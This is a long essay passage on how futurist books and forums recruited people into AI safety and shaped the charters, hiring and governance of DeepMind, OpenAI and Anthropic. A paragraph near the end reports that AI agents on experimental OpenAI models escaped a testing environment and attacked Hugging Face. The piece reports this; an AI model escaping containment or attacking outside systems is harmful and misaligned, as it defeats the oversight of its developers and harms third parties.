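Bergal urges caution with these figures because her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that do this kind of recruiting, and respondents knew who was asking. The results also mostly reflect what happened to people between 2020 and 2022.

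The survey's main result is that 60% of respondents named at least one program or organization that Bergal's team was funding. Bergal has an interest in this result, because her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and she argues in her post that more people should do this kind of work. 80,000 Hours, which her team funds, has an interest in it too. Its *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the survey to support the view that AI safety would have grown much less without such projects, though it also credits public excitement about language models. The 60% may be accurate for the people who answered, but Bergal's team found them partly through organizations it funds, so many of them would naturally credit those organizations.

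Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. In 2022, 80,000 Hours asked its own users which resource connected with effective altruism had influenced their careers most, and 61% named 80,000 Hours. In the funder's survey a year later, only 20% of respondents put it in their top four.

### What recruits say about the books they read

Bergal also asked nine people whose work she considers valuable how they had come to do it and what had mattered most. She admits she cherry-picked them to some extent. For eight of them, she published their story as summarized by the AI model Claude, followed by their own words about the most important influences.

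Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior such as deceiving their users. In his first week at university in 2015, somebody handed him a copy of *Superintelligence*. To prepare for work on AI safety, he added a computer science degree to his cognitive science studies and then began a doctorate in machine learning. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund funded him to do safety research on the side. He paused his doctorate the next year to join MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors. There he decided that the biggest problem was AI that only pretends to share its makers' goals, and that nobody was building tests for it.

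When Hobbhahn lists what mattered most, he names the people around him who already took AI safety seriously, the grants, MATS, and the people in the San Francisco Bay Area who encouraged him to try. He does not include the book. He says the grants meant "there was no excuse anymore" and that Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS.

Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, has a similar story. Somebody gave him *The Precipice* when he arrived at Harvard, and he joined seven to ten students who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss existential risk. He gives most of the credit to the students who kept reminding him to apply for things.

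Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, gives books more credit. He read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and LessWrong in high school in Australia, but didn't expect AGI any time soon until he came across the idea again through effective altruism in about 2020. By then he was doing a doctorate in physics, and his interests had moved from climate activism to modeling nuclear winter. *The Precipice* convinced him that AI was the most pressing existential risk and that he should work on it immediately. He ranks the book second among his influences, after his university's effective altruism group, with a workshop in Berkeley third and the Harry Potter novel fourth.

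Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, read the same novel at 14 and found LessWrong and effective altruism through it. Six years later he still expected to go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours changed his plans. The organization told him he was being too perfectionist about choosing a career and put him in touch with people working on safety. He nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but instead spent a year on three safety internships and then went to Anthropic.

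A book or blog plays a part in five of the nine stories, but only Kidd and Nanda list one among the things that mattered most. Usually, reading made someone curious or worried about AI, and then, sometimes years later, friends, a program or a grant gave them a way to act on it. Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants on AI policy for Coefficient Giving, guesses that without friends at Oxford who were already thinking about AI safety, it would have taken perhaps six months longer to take the subject seriously.

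The books may still have been important. The book may have led Hobbhahn to spend years preparing for the field, and without that preparation he might never have met the people he credits. People also tend to remember the last step before a decision better than the first. Bergal was arguing for programs and grants, so she had more reason to choose people whom programs had helped.

Some of these recruits now work for companies that build the most capable AI models. Commenting on the LessWrong copy of Bergal's post, one reader worried that recruiting for safety also supplies people who make AI more powerful. A commenter with access to MATS's career data replied that its alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in jobs advancing AI's abilities by about eight to one. The ratio depends on which jobs count as safety jobs at companies that do both kinds of work.

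### AI researchers outside the safety movement

The reading habits of other AI researchers look quite different. The twenty British researchers interviewed for *What AI researchers read* talked mostly about fiction, which is unsurprising because the questions were about leisure reading. Besides influencing career choices and helping to form communities, literature played four other roles for them, and Dillon gives examples of each:

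- Research focus: a researcher who works on computers that respond to emotion said Agatha Christie's novels had improved her understanding of human behavior.
- Communication with the public: researchers bring up *Frankenstein* or *The Terminator*, often to explain why their own work is nothing like it.
- Ethics: one interviewee used the films of Andrei Tarkovsky to think about minds, and another said *Madame Bovary* had made them more self-aware about ethics.
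- Imagining future societies: people named Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars novels, Iain M. Banks's Culture novels and, for a world without work, the Bloomsbury group of writers and artists.

These four roles concern people who were already doing research, so of all six only career choice is clearly about recruitment. Dillon adds that the stories AI researchers share seem to come mainly from white Anglo-American men, so books that make some people feel they belong may put others off. Fiction can also inspire unsuccessful research. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky was so taken with the space elevator in Arthur C. Clarke's fiction that he spent six months with government scientists trying and failing to design one.

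By 2022, eight years after *Superintelligence* came out, the writing popular among effective altruists had not reached most AI researchers. Vael Gates interviewed nearly 100 of them that year, and only 39% had heard of AI alignment, according to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*. Around the same time, Hobbhahn, a doctoral student who had come to the subject through a bestseller, talked to more than 100 academics about AI safety. He recommended sending academics papers that their community already accepted, rather than relying on bestsellers, and explaining the arguments without trying to convert anyone.

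### An experiment with random readings

None of this evidence can fully separate the effect of a text from the kind of person who chooses to read it. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people read, as Field (2025) did with AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, and 9% worked on AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They then read a short passage, which a computer had assigned at random, and rated the statements again. There were four passages:

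- a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist whose support for Bostrom had impressed Karnofsky;
- part of "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning about several new technologies that the computer scientist Bill Joy published in 2000;
- part of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays in which the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI within a few years;
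- a *Wired* article about preventing the misuse of AI, which served as the comparison because it didn't mention AGI or extinction.

Participants were slightly more worried on average after the reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The passage from *Situational Awareness* did not clearly move people more than the *Wired* article did. Participants found Russell's passage the most convincing of the four.

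This is a real result against the idea that a few vivid pages can convert experts, but the experiment could only have picked up a large effect. Just 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. Ratings of statements like the one about catastrophic risks had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups of that size, with the usual 5% threshold for significance, the difference would have to be about

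2.8 × 1.2 × √(2/22) ≈ 1 point.

That's a quarter of the distance from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", a lot to expect from less than five minutes of reading, when Tallinn spent most of a year on Yudkowsky's posts. Comparing each person's answers before and after makes the test sensitive to smaller shifts than this, but it would probably still miss a small one. A small shift could matter for recruitment, since a field that employs a few thousand people needs to persuade only a few in every thousand readers.

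One participant complained that a passage predicting growth over so many years resembled the "thinking that Kurzweil used in his books", in which a chip reaches human-level intelligence once it has as many transistors as the brain has neurons. The complaint was almost certainly about Aschenbrenner, and it is a little unfair to Kurzweil, who thought software was needed too. But it suggests why this kind of argument can backfire with experts, who may already have made up their minds about extrapolating from graphs.

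Field also asked participants how well they knew various terms, and the abstract misreports one of the results. It gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, a central idea in *Superintelligence*, but in the detailed results that is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and the remaining 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. So at least 37% had heard of it, and the true figure could be much higher.

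People who knew the safety terms better tended to worry more, and Field suggests that some of the skepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the arguments. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was weak, at −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The cause could also run the other way, because people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it. That could also explain a starker difference in the survey. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, only 15% (about four people) thought people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

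### Have the newer texts changed careers?

The best-known recent examples of futurist writing all came out after the 2023 survey. They include *Situational Awareness*, the AI 2027 scenario, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Bergal names all three as popular content for broad audiences, but doesn't say how many people changed jobs because of them. She also warns would-be authors that most works reach very few people, though a few reach a great many.

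Futurist writers mostly report how much attention their work got. In the weeks after the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, almost a million people visited its website and 166,000 watched an interview about it with Dwarkesh Patel. Members of the team gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. These are impressive numbers for a long and detailed forecast, but they don't show how many visitors read it to the end or changed careers because of it.

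The career of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, is better evidence. In 2021 he wrote a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like", which described the next few years of AI with surprising accuracy. OpenAI hired him for its policy team a year later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* implies that the company had noticed the post. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, also worked on AI 2027, so he has a reason to make the earlier forecast look important. If he is right, the post got Kokotajlo the job by showing what he could do, and it didn't have to change any reader's views.

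*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a *New York Times* bestseller. In December 2025, MIRI began its first fundraiser in six years, hoping to raise $6 million, and said that millions of people had seen interviews with Yudkowsky or Soares (MIRI, 2025). It also set out to hire more communications staff, citing the book's success. The book therefore helped create a few jobs at the organization behind it, but this doesn't show that it persuaded anyone to apply for them.

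The book also has a different purpose from the Sequences. Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences partly to find people for MIRI's technical research, which remained its main work until about 2022. MIRI now wants to convince the public and governments that the race to build superintelligence is heading for disaster. A reader it persuades might write to a politician or turn down an offer from a frontier lab, and a survey of people who work in the field would not record either action.

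Others have still used the book to recruit. 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) explains why the organization made a video about the book. A web page for the video's viewers offered a newsletter, a free book and job leads (80,000 Hours). These sign-ups could eventually provide the missing evidence, because an organization that knows when people signed up can ask them a year later what they are doing. A year might be long enough, since many people, including some university students, start doing useful work within a year of getting involved, according to a reply under Bergal's post that is apparently her own. If so, a new survey could already include people whom AI 2027 or the book brought into the field.

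## How the founders' reading entered lab missions, hiring and governance

The people these texts drew into AI went on to write mission statements, charters and contracts. Some provisions closely resemble ideas from *Superintelligence* or LessWrong, but this is weak evidence of borrowing because they could have other origins. Charities have to serve the public, investors make their own demands, and governments were debating dangerous technology long before anyone proposed AGI. The drafters could settle the question by naming their sources, but they rarely have.

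### DeepMind and the hope for a single project

According to TIME, DeepMind's founders wanted to solve intelligence by developing AGI, and then use AGI to solve humanity's problems. The plan resembles I. J. Good's idea of a last invention, which Legg could have picked up from Kurzweil or Yudkowsky. Hassabis had his own reason for the plan, which was that he wanted a machine that could help him understand the universe.

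When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale, and they also wanted to keep their technology out of weapons. According to the LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, Hassabis hoped to manage the risks of AI by getting the best developers onto one team. Mallaby calls this the "singleton vision". "Singleton" is Bostrom's term for a world with a single decision-maker, which he thought might follow if one project got a decisive lead. But Mallaby may have chosen the word himself, and people also compared the plan to the Manhattan Project. The ethics board has a more ordinary precedent in the committees that hospitals and universities have used for decades.

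The board met at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, with guests including Musk and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Both heard DeepMind's plans and then backed OpenAI, and Hassabis felt they had double-crossed him. Musk had already tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014, allegedly to safeguard it for humanity, and in June 2015 he agreed to Altman's plan for a new lab. If the board met after that, one of its guests was already a competitor. Musk didn't trust those in charge of DeepMind, and a single project can prevent a race only if people outside it trust whoever runs it.

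Google let the board lapse. DeepMind spent years negotiating for more independence and gave up in 2021. Internal bodies, including an AGI safety council led by Legg, now handle oversight. In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons.

### OpenAI's mission statement

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity". OpenAI announced in December 2015 that its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit "humanity as a whole". Musk and Altman had both recommended the book by then, so they may well have had the passage in mind.

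The founders didn't need to read Bostrom to write such a mission. An American charity has to serve a public purpose and can't exist to enrich its owners, so a lawyer who had never heard of him might have written something similar. Musk, who runs a rocket company, may also have known the 1958 law that created NASA, which dedicated American activities in space to "the benefit of all mankind".

OpenAI had to describe its mission every year in its tax filings. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared the wording:

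| Tax year | Mission, or what changed in it |
|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Help the world build safe AI, spread its benefits widely, and share plans and capabilities openly. |
| 2018 and 2019 | OpenAI drops the sentence about sharing openly. |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity". |
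| 2021 | OpenAI will now build "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and deploy it responsibly. |
| 2022 and 2023 | The AI should "safely" benefit humanity. |
| 2024 | "Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." |

The mission has had six versions, so it changed five times. Gioino reports that every filing before the last one included the word "safely", but only the filings for 2022 and 2023 did. Earlier filings mentioned "safe AI technology".

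The mission sentence in OpenAI's 2024 tax filing comes from its 2018 Charter. The filing leaves out the Charter's definition of AGI and the promise that followed the mission, to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI". It also drops the phrase about financial return, which is probably the more revealing change. In late 2024 OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it became a more conventional company, and its investors clearly wanted a return.

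Only the removal of the sentence about openness may be linked to a blog. After Musk forwarded Scott Alexander's "Should AI Be Open?" to his co-founders in 2016, Sutskever argued for sharing less over time. The promise disappeared from the filing for 2018. OpenAI predicted in its Charter, published the same year, that safety and security concerns would "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". But Altman had been thinking about limits on publication before Alexander wrote his post, and companies often keep research secret for commercial reasons. Nuclear physicists also withheld fission results in 1940 to keep them from Germany.

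### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI defined AGI in the Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described the company as "all-in on AGI". The Charter's strangest provision concerns what OpenAI would do if somebody else was about to get there first. It committed itself to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project under these conditions:

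- The project shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously.
- It comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, for example because it is more likely than not to succeed within two years.
- The two sides work out the details in an agreement for that particular case.

The stated reason was fear of a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". For example, if the leading project wants a year to test its system but a competitor is three months behind, it can spend only three months on testing before it loses its lead. If the competitor stops, the leader can take the full year, and if the competitor's engineers join in, they may find problems the leader would have missed.

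Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had studied this problem at the Future of Humanity Institute in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, teams can speed up by taking less care, and the chance of disaster depends on how careless the winner is. Adding teams can increase the danger. Legg had come even closer to OpenAI's clause in 2009, when he proposed that once one team got near AGI, everybody should concentrate on making that team's design safe.

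Nuclear history also has a precedent from 1943, when Britain folded its atomic bomb project into the larger American one. Altman's first description of OpenAI to Musk, as a Manhattan Project for AI, shows that he had been thinking about that period.

Dario Amodei, then leading safety research at OpenAI, began drafting a charter in early 2018 and argued for the clause over weeks of conversations with Altman and Brockman. Tech Brew also reports, from Amodei's own notes, that he advocated it. He knew Bostrom's ideas at least through friends such as Karnofsky, but no drafter has publicly traced the clause to a particular text. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains it only as a way to avoid racing late in AGI development. The Charter drew on feedback from many people inside and outside the company, so the clause may not have a single source.

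One obvious weakness of the clause is that it doesn't apply to a reckless competitor, the kind most likely to cause a disaster. Another is that OpenAI decides for itself whether another project is safe enough and close enough to AGI, and even what counts as AGI. Keegan (2025) noted in *Altman* that in January 2025 Altman expected AGI during Donald Trump's presidency but admitted to changing what he meant by AGI.

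The clause came under commercial pressure within about a year. In 2019, while OpenAI was negotiating a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with this clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. According to his notes, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman doesn't remember this. The notes are an early record, but Amodei may not be a neutral source, since he later left to found a competitor.

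OpenAI also created a for-profit arm that year and capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors. Anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said that without a cap it might try to "capture value without bound" and release something catastrophically dangerous. Bostrom had suggested in *Superintelligence* that AI companies might promise to share profits above some enormous threshold with everyone. But OpenAI also needed money that donors weren't giving, and a nonprofit can't sell shares in itself. The cap let it attract investors and still call itself a charity. At the 2026 trial Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

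### Anthropic's policies

Anthropic's "Core Views on AI Safety", published in March 2023, warned that competition could push companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy AI. It also compared people supervising a very capable AI to a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Both worries were familiar to readers of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The founders expected AI to become this capable soon mostly because of their own experiments on scaling.

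Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy followed in September. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they could be and set the precautions each level required. If a model's abilities got ahead of the precautions, Anthropic would pause training. *Superintelligence* had likewise argued that safety measures have to be ready before a dangerous machine is, since there may be no second chance.

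The drafters said they modeled the levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which set rules for how laboratories handle dangerous germs. They also credited ARC Evals, a group at the nonprofit Paul Christiano had founded, so people from the LessWrong circle helped shape the policy.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause regardless of what other companies did. Jared Kaplan said that stopping alone made little sense while competitors were moving ahead. Vinge had objected to a ban for much the same reason.

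The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to stop investors from controlling Anthropic. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and a special class of shares lets them choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The trust's name resembles longtermist vocabulary. Two of the five original trustees, Christiano and Zach Robinson, also came from longtermist circles. Robinson ran an organization that hosted effective altruist projects.

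The legal structure of Anthropic's trust has familiar precedents. Delaware already allowed companies to pursue a public benefit alongside profit, and many technology founders keep control through special shares. Several of Anthropic's founders had also just left OpenAI because they didn't trust its leaders, which is reason enough to want an outside check. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent, which limits the trustees' power.

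### Belief in AGI as a hiring filter

Legg used to ask DeepMind applicants about AGI, talk about how soon it might arrive and what could go wrong, and watch how they reacted. "A lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers," he told TIME. He wanted people who were comfortable thinking beyond what was possible at the time. DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, said her conversations with him left her worried about her children's future.

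Altman used the same belief to recruit. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years* (2025), he explained how OpenAI had hired so many leading researchers with less money than its competitors. He said the pitch was "just come build AGI", and that it was so heretical that "you filter out 99% of the world" and get only the really talented, original thinkers. In Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future*, he recalled that people in the field "weren't allowed to say" they were pursuing AGI.

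Altman's arithmetic works only if talented researchers are more likely to believe in AGI. Suppose there are 10,000 AI researchers, 500 of them exceptional, and the pitch appeals to 1%. If belief is unrelated to talent, the pitch will attract 100 people, about five of them exceptional, which is the same proportion as in the whole field. Altman may be right that people willing to defy their colleagues are more original than average. A simpler explanation is that some excellent researchers already wanted to build AGI, and hardly anyone else would hire them to do it.

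OpenAI also made a moral pitch to recruits. Sutskever, who turned down $6 million a year from Google, has said it told them they were going to save the world. Employees who believed that might accept lower pay, as many did. The pitch resembles the case for joining the Singularity Institute, though religious orders, charities and armies also recruit by offering an important purpose.

Somebody could pass Legg's test for belief in AGI by finding superintelligence thrilling rather than frightening. The filter also became weaker as the companies grew. By 2023 Legg had started an AGI community inside Google DeepMind with about 600 members, around a quarter of the employees. The rest may have believed in AGI too, but they evidently didn't have to join the community to work there.

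### The board crisis of 2023

At a birthday party in Los Angeles in November 2023, Peter Thiel warned Altman about Yudkowsky. Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* that Thiel told Altman Yudkowsky had programmed half the people in Altman's company to believe in the dangers of AI. Thiel himself had paid for much of Yudkowsky's early work.

Within days OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying publicly that he had not been "consistently candid". Sutskever had sent other directors about 70 pages of internal messages and other documents, including a memo that listed "Lying" first among Altman's alleged habits. Two of the directors who voted with Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy.

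Altman's advisers blamed rogue effective altruists. That explanation suited them because it shifted attention from Altman's honesty to his critics' beliefs. The memos mostly concern alleged deception, including about safety procedures, and a board could fire a chief executive for that at any company. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Fear of AGI probably made the directors less willing to overlook the alleged deception. Sutskever told a colleague he didn't think Altman should have his "finger on the button", a nuclear comparison that matters only if AGI is going to be built.

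The structure of the company mattered more than the directors' reading. OpenAI had declared in the Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and the nonprofit's directors had the power to put that duty ahead of the company's survival. Employees complained in an open letter that the board had told managers that destroying the company could be "consistent with the mission". This was defensible under the Charter, because OpenAI also fulfills its mission if its work helps others build beneficial AGI. During the crisis, the board asked Dario Amodei about merging with Anthropic, and he declined. This was the closest OpenAI has come to joining a competitor, although nobody claimed that the Charter's conditions had been met.

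More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed the letter, threatening to leave unless Altman returned. That is hard to reconcile with Thiel's claim about half the company, but the signatures are an imperfect measure of what employees believed. An investor was about to buy employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation and indicated that the deal depended on Altman's return. Some people who hesitated to sign got calls from colleagues pleading with them to do so. And someone who feared AGI might still have preferred keeping OpenAI under Altman to having much of its staff move to Microsoft.

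Altman was back in less than five days, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats on the board. The directors had the legal authority to put the mission first, but they couldn't use it for long against the company's employees and investors.

### What the 2025 restructuring kept

OpenAI needed permission from the attorneys general of California and Delaware to change its structure, because they enforce charity law. California's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes an 18-month investigation, followed by concessions to ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritized safety.

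OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 removed the cap on profits and left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the company. Microsoft got 27%, and employees and other investors hold the rest. The nonprofit kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Gioino writes that it ceded 74% of its control, but that figure describes ownership.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions. On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. The company also had to adopt the Charter as its principles for carrying out the mission. The promise to stop competing, whatever first inspired it, therefore remains on paper partly because state officials enforced charity law.

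It is much less clear that OpenAI would keep its promise to step aside. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, listed democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability, but did not repeat the promise. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June and the agreements with the states still applied, so Desmarais (2026) went too far in concluding, in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But when OpenAI (2026) published its policy agenda in June, it named the five new principles as its guide.

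Altman wrote that he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". Unlike the Charter's promise, this cooperation wouldn't require a competitor to be ahead, but Altman names no trigger for it and doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing. Not For Private Gain has asked the company whether it still stands by the Charter's commitment and how it would carry it out.

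The fear of a single winner has lasted better. In his principles, Altman contrasts a future in which a few companies control superintelligence with one in which people hold power in "a decentralized way". On his blog the same month, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and argued that nobody should have the ring. Musk had used the same Tolkien image in 2015. Altman's argument also suits a company that wants to sell AI to as many people as possible.

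Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and that nobody had pushed back. That July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its models were responsible. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs.

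OpenAI used the vocabulary of AI safety to describe the attack, calling it a potential loss-of-control "warning shot". The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects that language, criticizing "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok" and calling the attack an entirely foreseeable result of testing dangerous models without proper oversight. California's lawyers are suing both the company and the Foundation under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

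Ordinary law has also affected OpenAI's internal safety rules. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to stop further development if a model reaches a critical level of danger and OpenAI lacks adequate safeguards. In May 2026 it published a narrower Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. The state can enforce this version with penalties, but it omits the commitment to stop development. OpenAI did pause some training and testing that summer when its model Astra approached the critical level for hacking. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

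In September Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the Foundation. Christiano, a researcher from the LessWrong circle and one of Anthropic's original trustees, now helps oversee OpenAI. His appointment met a deadline in OpenAI's agreement with California, which required a second director who served only the nonprofit. The other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the critics' *OpenAI Report Card*.

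Those nine may soon answer to many more investors. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, days before news that 42 state attorneys general were investigating its handling of user safety, data and child protection (Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that, once the shares are trading, the Foundation will still appoint the directors and the safety committee will keep its powers.

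## Which risks the early writing foresaw, and which it missed

Many of the dates predicted in the books and posts that drew people into AI have now passed, so we can check them. I. J. Good's date passed first. In 1962 he guessed that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, after somebody had spent roughly $500 million on the machine that started it. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, according to Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy.

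The Extropians also made forecasts with dates. In 1995 Eric Drexler, the computer scientist Nick Szabo and five others estimated when people would have unlimited biological lifespans and self-reproducing machines that eat asteroids. Tabarrok (2023) looked back at their answers in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*. In 1993 Drexler had told *Wired* that by around 2015 a pocket would hold "a million modern supercomputers", a prediction that Elon University keeps in a collection of old forecasts.

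| Who, and when | What they expected | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | An intelligence explosion in 1978 | Nothing of the kind for decades |
| Drexler, 1993 | A million supercomputers in a pocket by about 2015 | A good phone equals about 50 supercomputers of 1993 |
| Seven Extropians, 1995 | Unlimited lifespans and asteroid-eating machines | Neither exists |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | $2,000 of chips match the brain in 2020 | In 2025, $2,000 bought about a sixth of what he thought necessary |
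| Kurzweil, 1999 | A computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | A language model passed a five-minute version in 2025 |
| Legg, 2011 | By the end of 2019, a "proto-AGI" that has learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language | DeepMind's Gato did most of this in 2022 |
| Legg, 2011 | A 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 | Not yet due |

Two of these comparisons are rough. The fastest supercomputer of mid-1993 did about 60 billion calculations a second, and a good phone now does about 3 trillion. The $2,000 is the price of a graphics card whose maker advertises 3.4 × 10¹⁵ very simple operations a second, which is the most generous way to count.

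The forecasts about computers came much closer than those about biology and nanotechnology. One Extropian, Finney (1999), expected something like this. In *Re: Paths to Uploading*, posted that January, he reminded the list that fusion, AI and space colonies had all been twenty years away since the 1950s, while the internet, which nobody had anticipated, had changed the world. Players of an online forecasting game at the time expected nanotechnology in the early 2020s, but Finney thought both nanotechnology and AI would stay twenty years off. He was right about nanotechnology and, for a long time, about AI.

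Kurzweil's record depends on who grades it. He reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and counted 127, or 86%, as correct or essentially correct. In *futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu graded a set of well-known futurists and gave Kurzweil 7%. Differences in strictness and in the choice of predictions probably explain much of the gap. Volunteers on LessWrong also graded his predictions, and a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that several about software, such as translation apps for ordinary conversation, came true many years late. A strict grader has to mark those wrong, but someone who read the predictions in 1999 and went to work on machine translation because of them would still have chosen well.

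### How much credit Legg deserves

Legg has kept his date but now says more about what should arrive by then. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gives even odds that by 2028 an artificial agent will handle the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI", which would include achievements like new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. Progress hasn't followed that order, since AI systems have already proved theorems that defeated mathematicians for generations but still get some simple questions about pictures wrong. People may well disagree in 2028 about whether he was right.

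Legg's forecast looks good beside other experts' forecasts from the time. In a 2005 survey, 26 contributors to official reports on new technology estimated when it would be possible to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain". Their median answer was 2085, according to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*. Equivalence to a brain is arguably a stricter test than Legg's, but that hardly explains the 57-year gap between the forecasts. Computer scientists had done better in a 1972 survey. Muehlhauser reports that the most common answer, given by 42% of the 67 respondents, was that machines would take more than 50 years to reach the adult human level.

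Some of Legg's success may still be luck. Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* collected 95 forecasts of when AI would arrive and found that the experts contradicted each other. With that many dates, a few were bound to be close. The forecasters also weren't independent. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of one collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and people, including Legg, whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. If several people who had read the same books all named the 2020s, their agreement is only slightly stronger evidence than a single forecast.

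### A program that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky pictured programmers writing an AI's code, including its goals, and the AI then rewriting that code. Today's labs instead train large neural networks on human writing. Such a network is a vast collection of numbers that no programmer chose and nobody can read like a program. Its developers choose the data, the size and the training method, then test the network to find out how it behaves. The Singularity Institute had asked how an AI could rewrite itself a thousand times without changing its goal, a question that assumes somebody has already managed to write the goal down.

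Other futurists came closer. In 1962, Good suggested building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, and only then teaching it how it was made. Kurzweil expected both "massively parallel neural nets" and genetic algorithms to be widely used, but genetic algorithms never became nearly as important. In 2011, Legg thought the people who understood the first human-level AI would probably scale it up themselves before it began to improve itself. So far people have done the scaling, with AI taking on more and more of the programming.

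The old idea of self-improvement survives in a different form, with AI systems helping to build their successors. Some former Extropians still expect something nearer to the original. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* describes a debate among them in which some participants saw language models as mere tools for building a later system, possibly a transparent "white box" that reasons like a scientist.

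### One project or several

Robin Hanson had doubted since 2008 that one project could leave everyone else behind. His post "Fund UberTool?", which opens the collected debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, is about tools that improve other tools. If tool A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A, the loop can speed up progress in all three. Hanson didn't believe that a company that found an especially good loop could keep it private and outgrow the world economy, because useful ideas spread.

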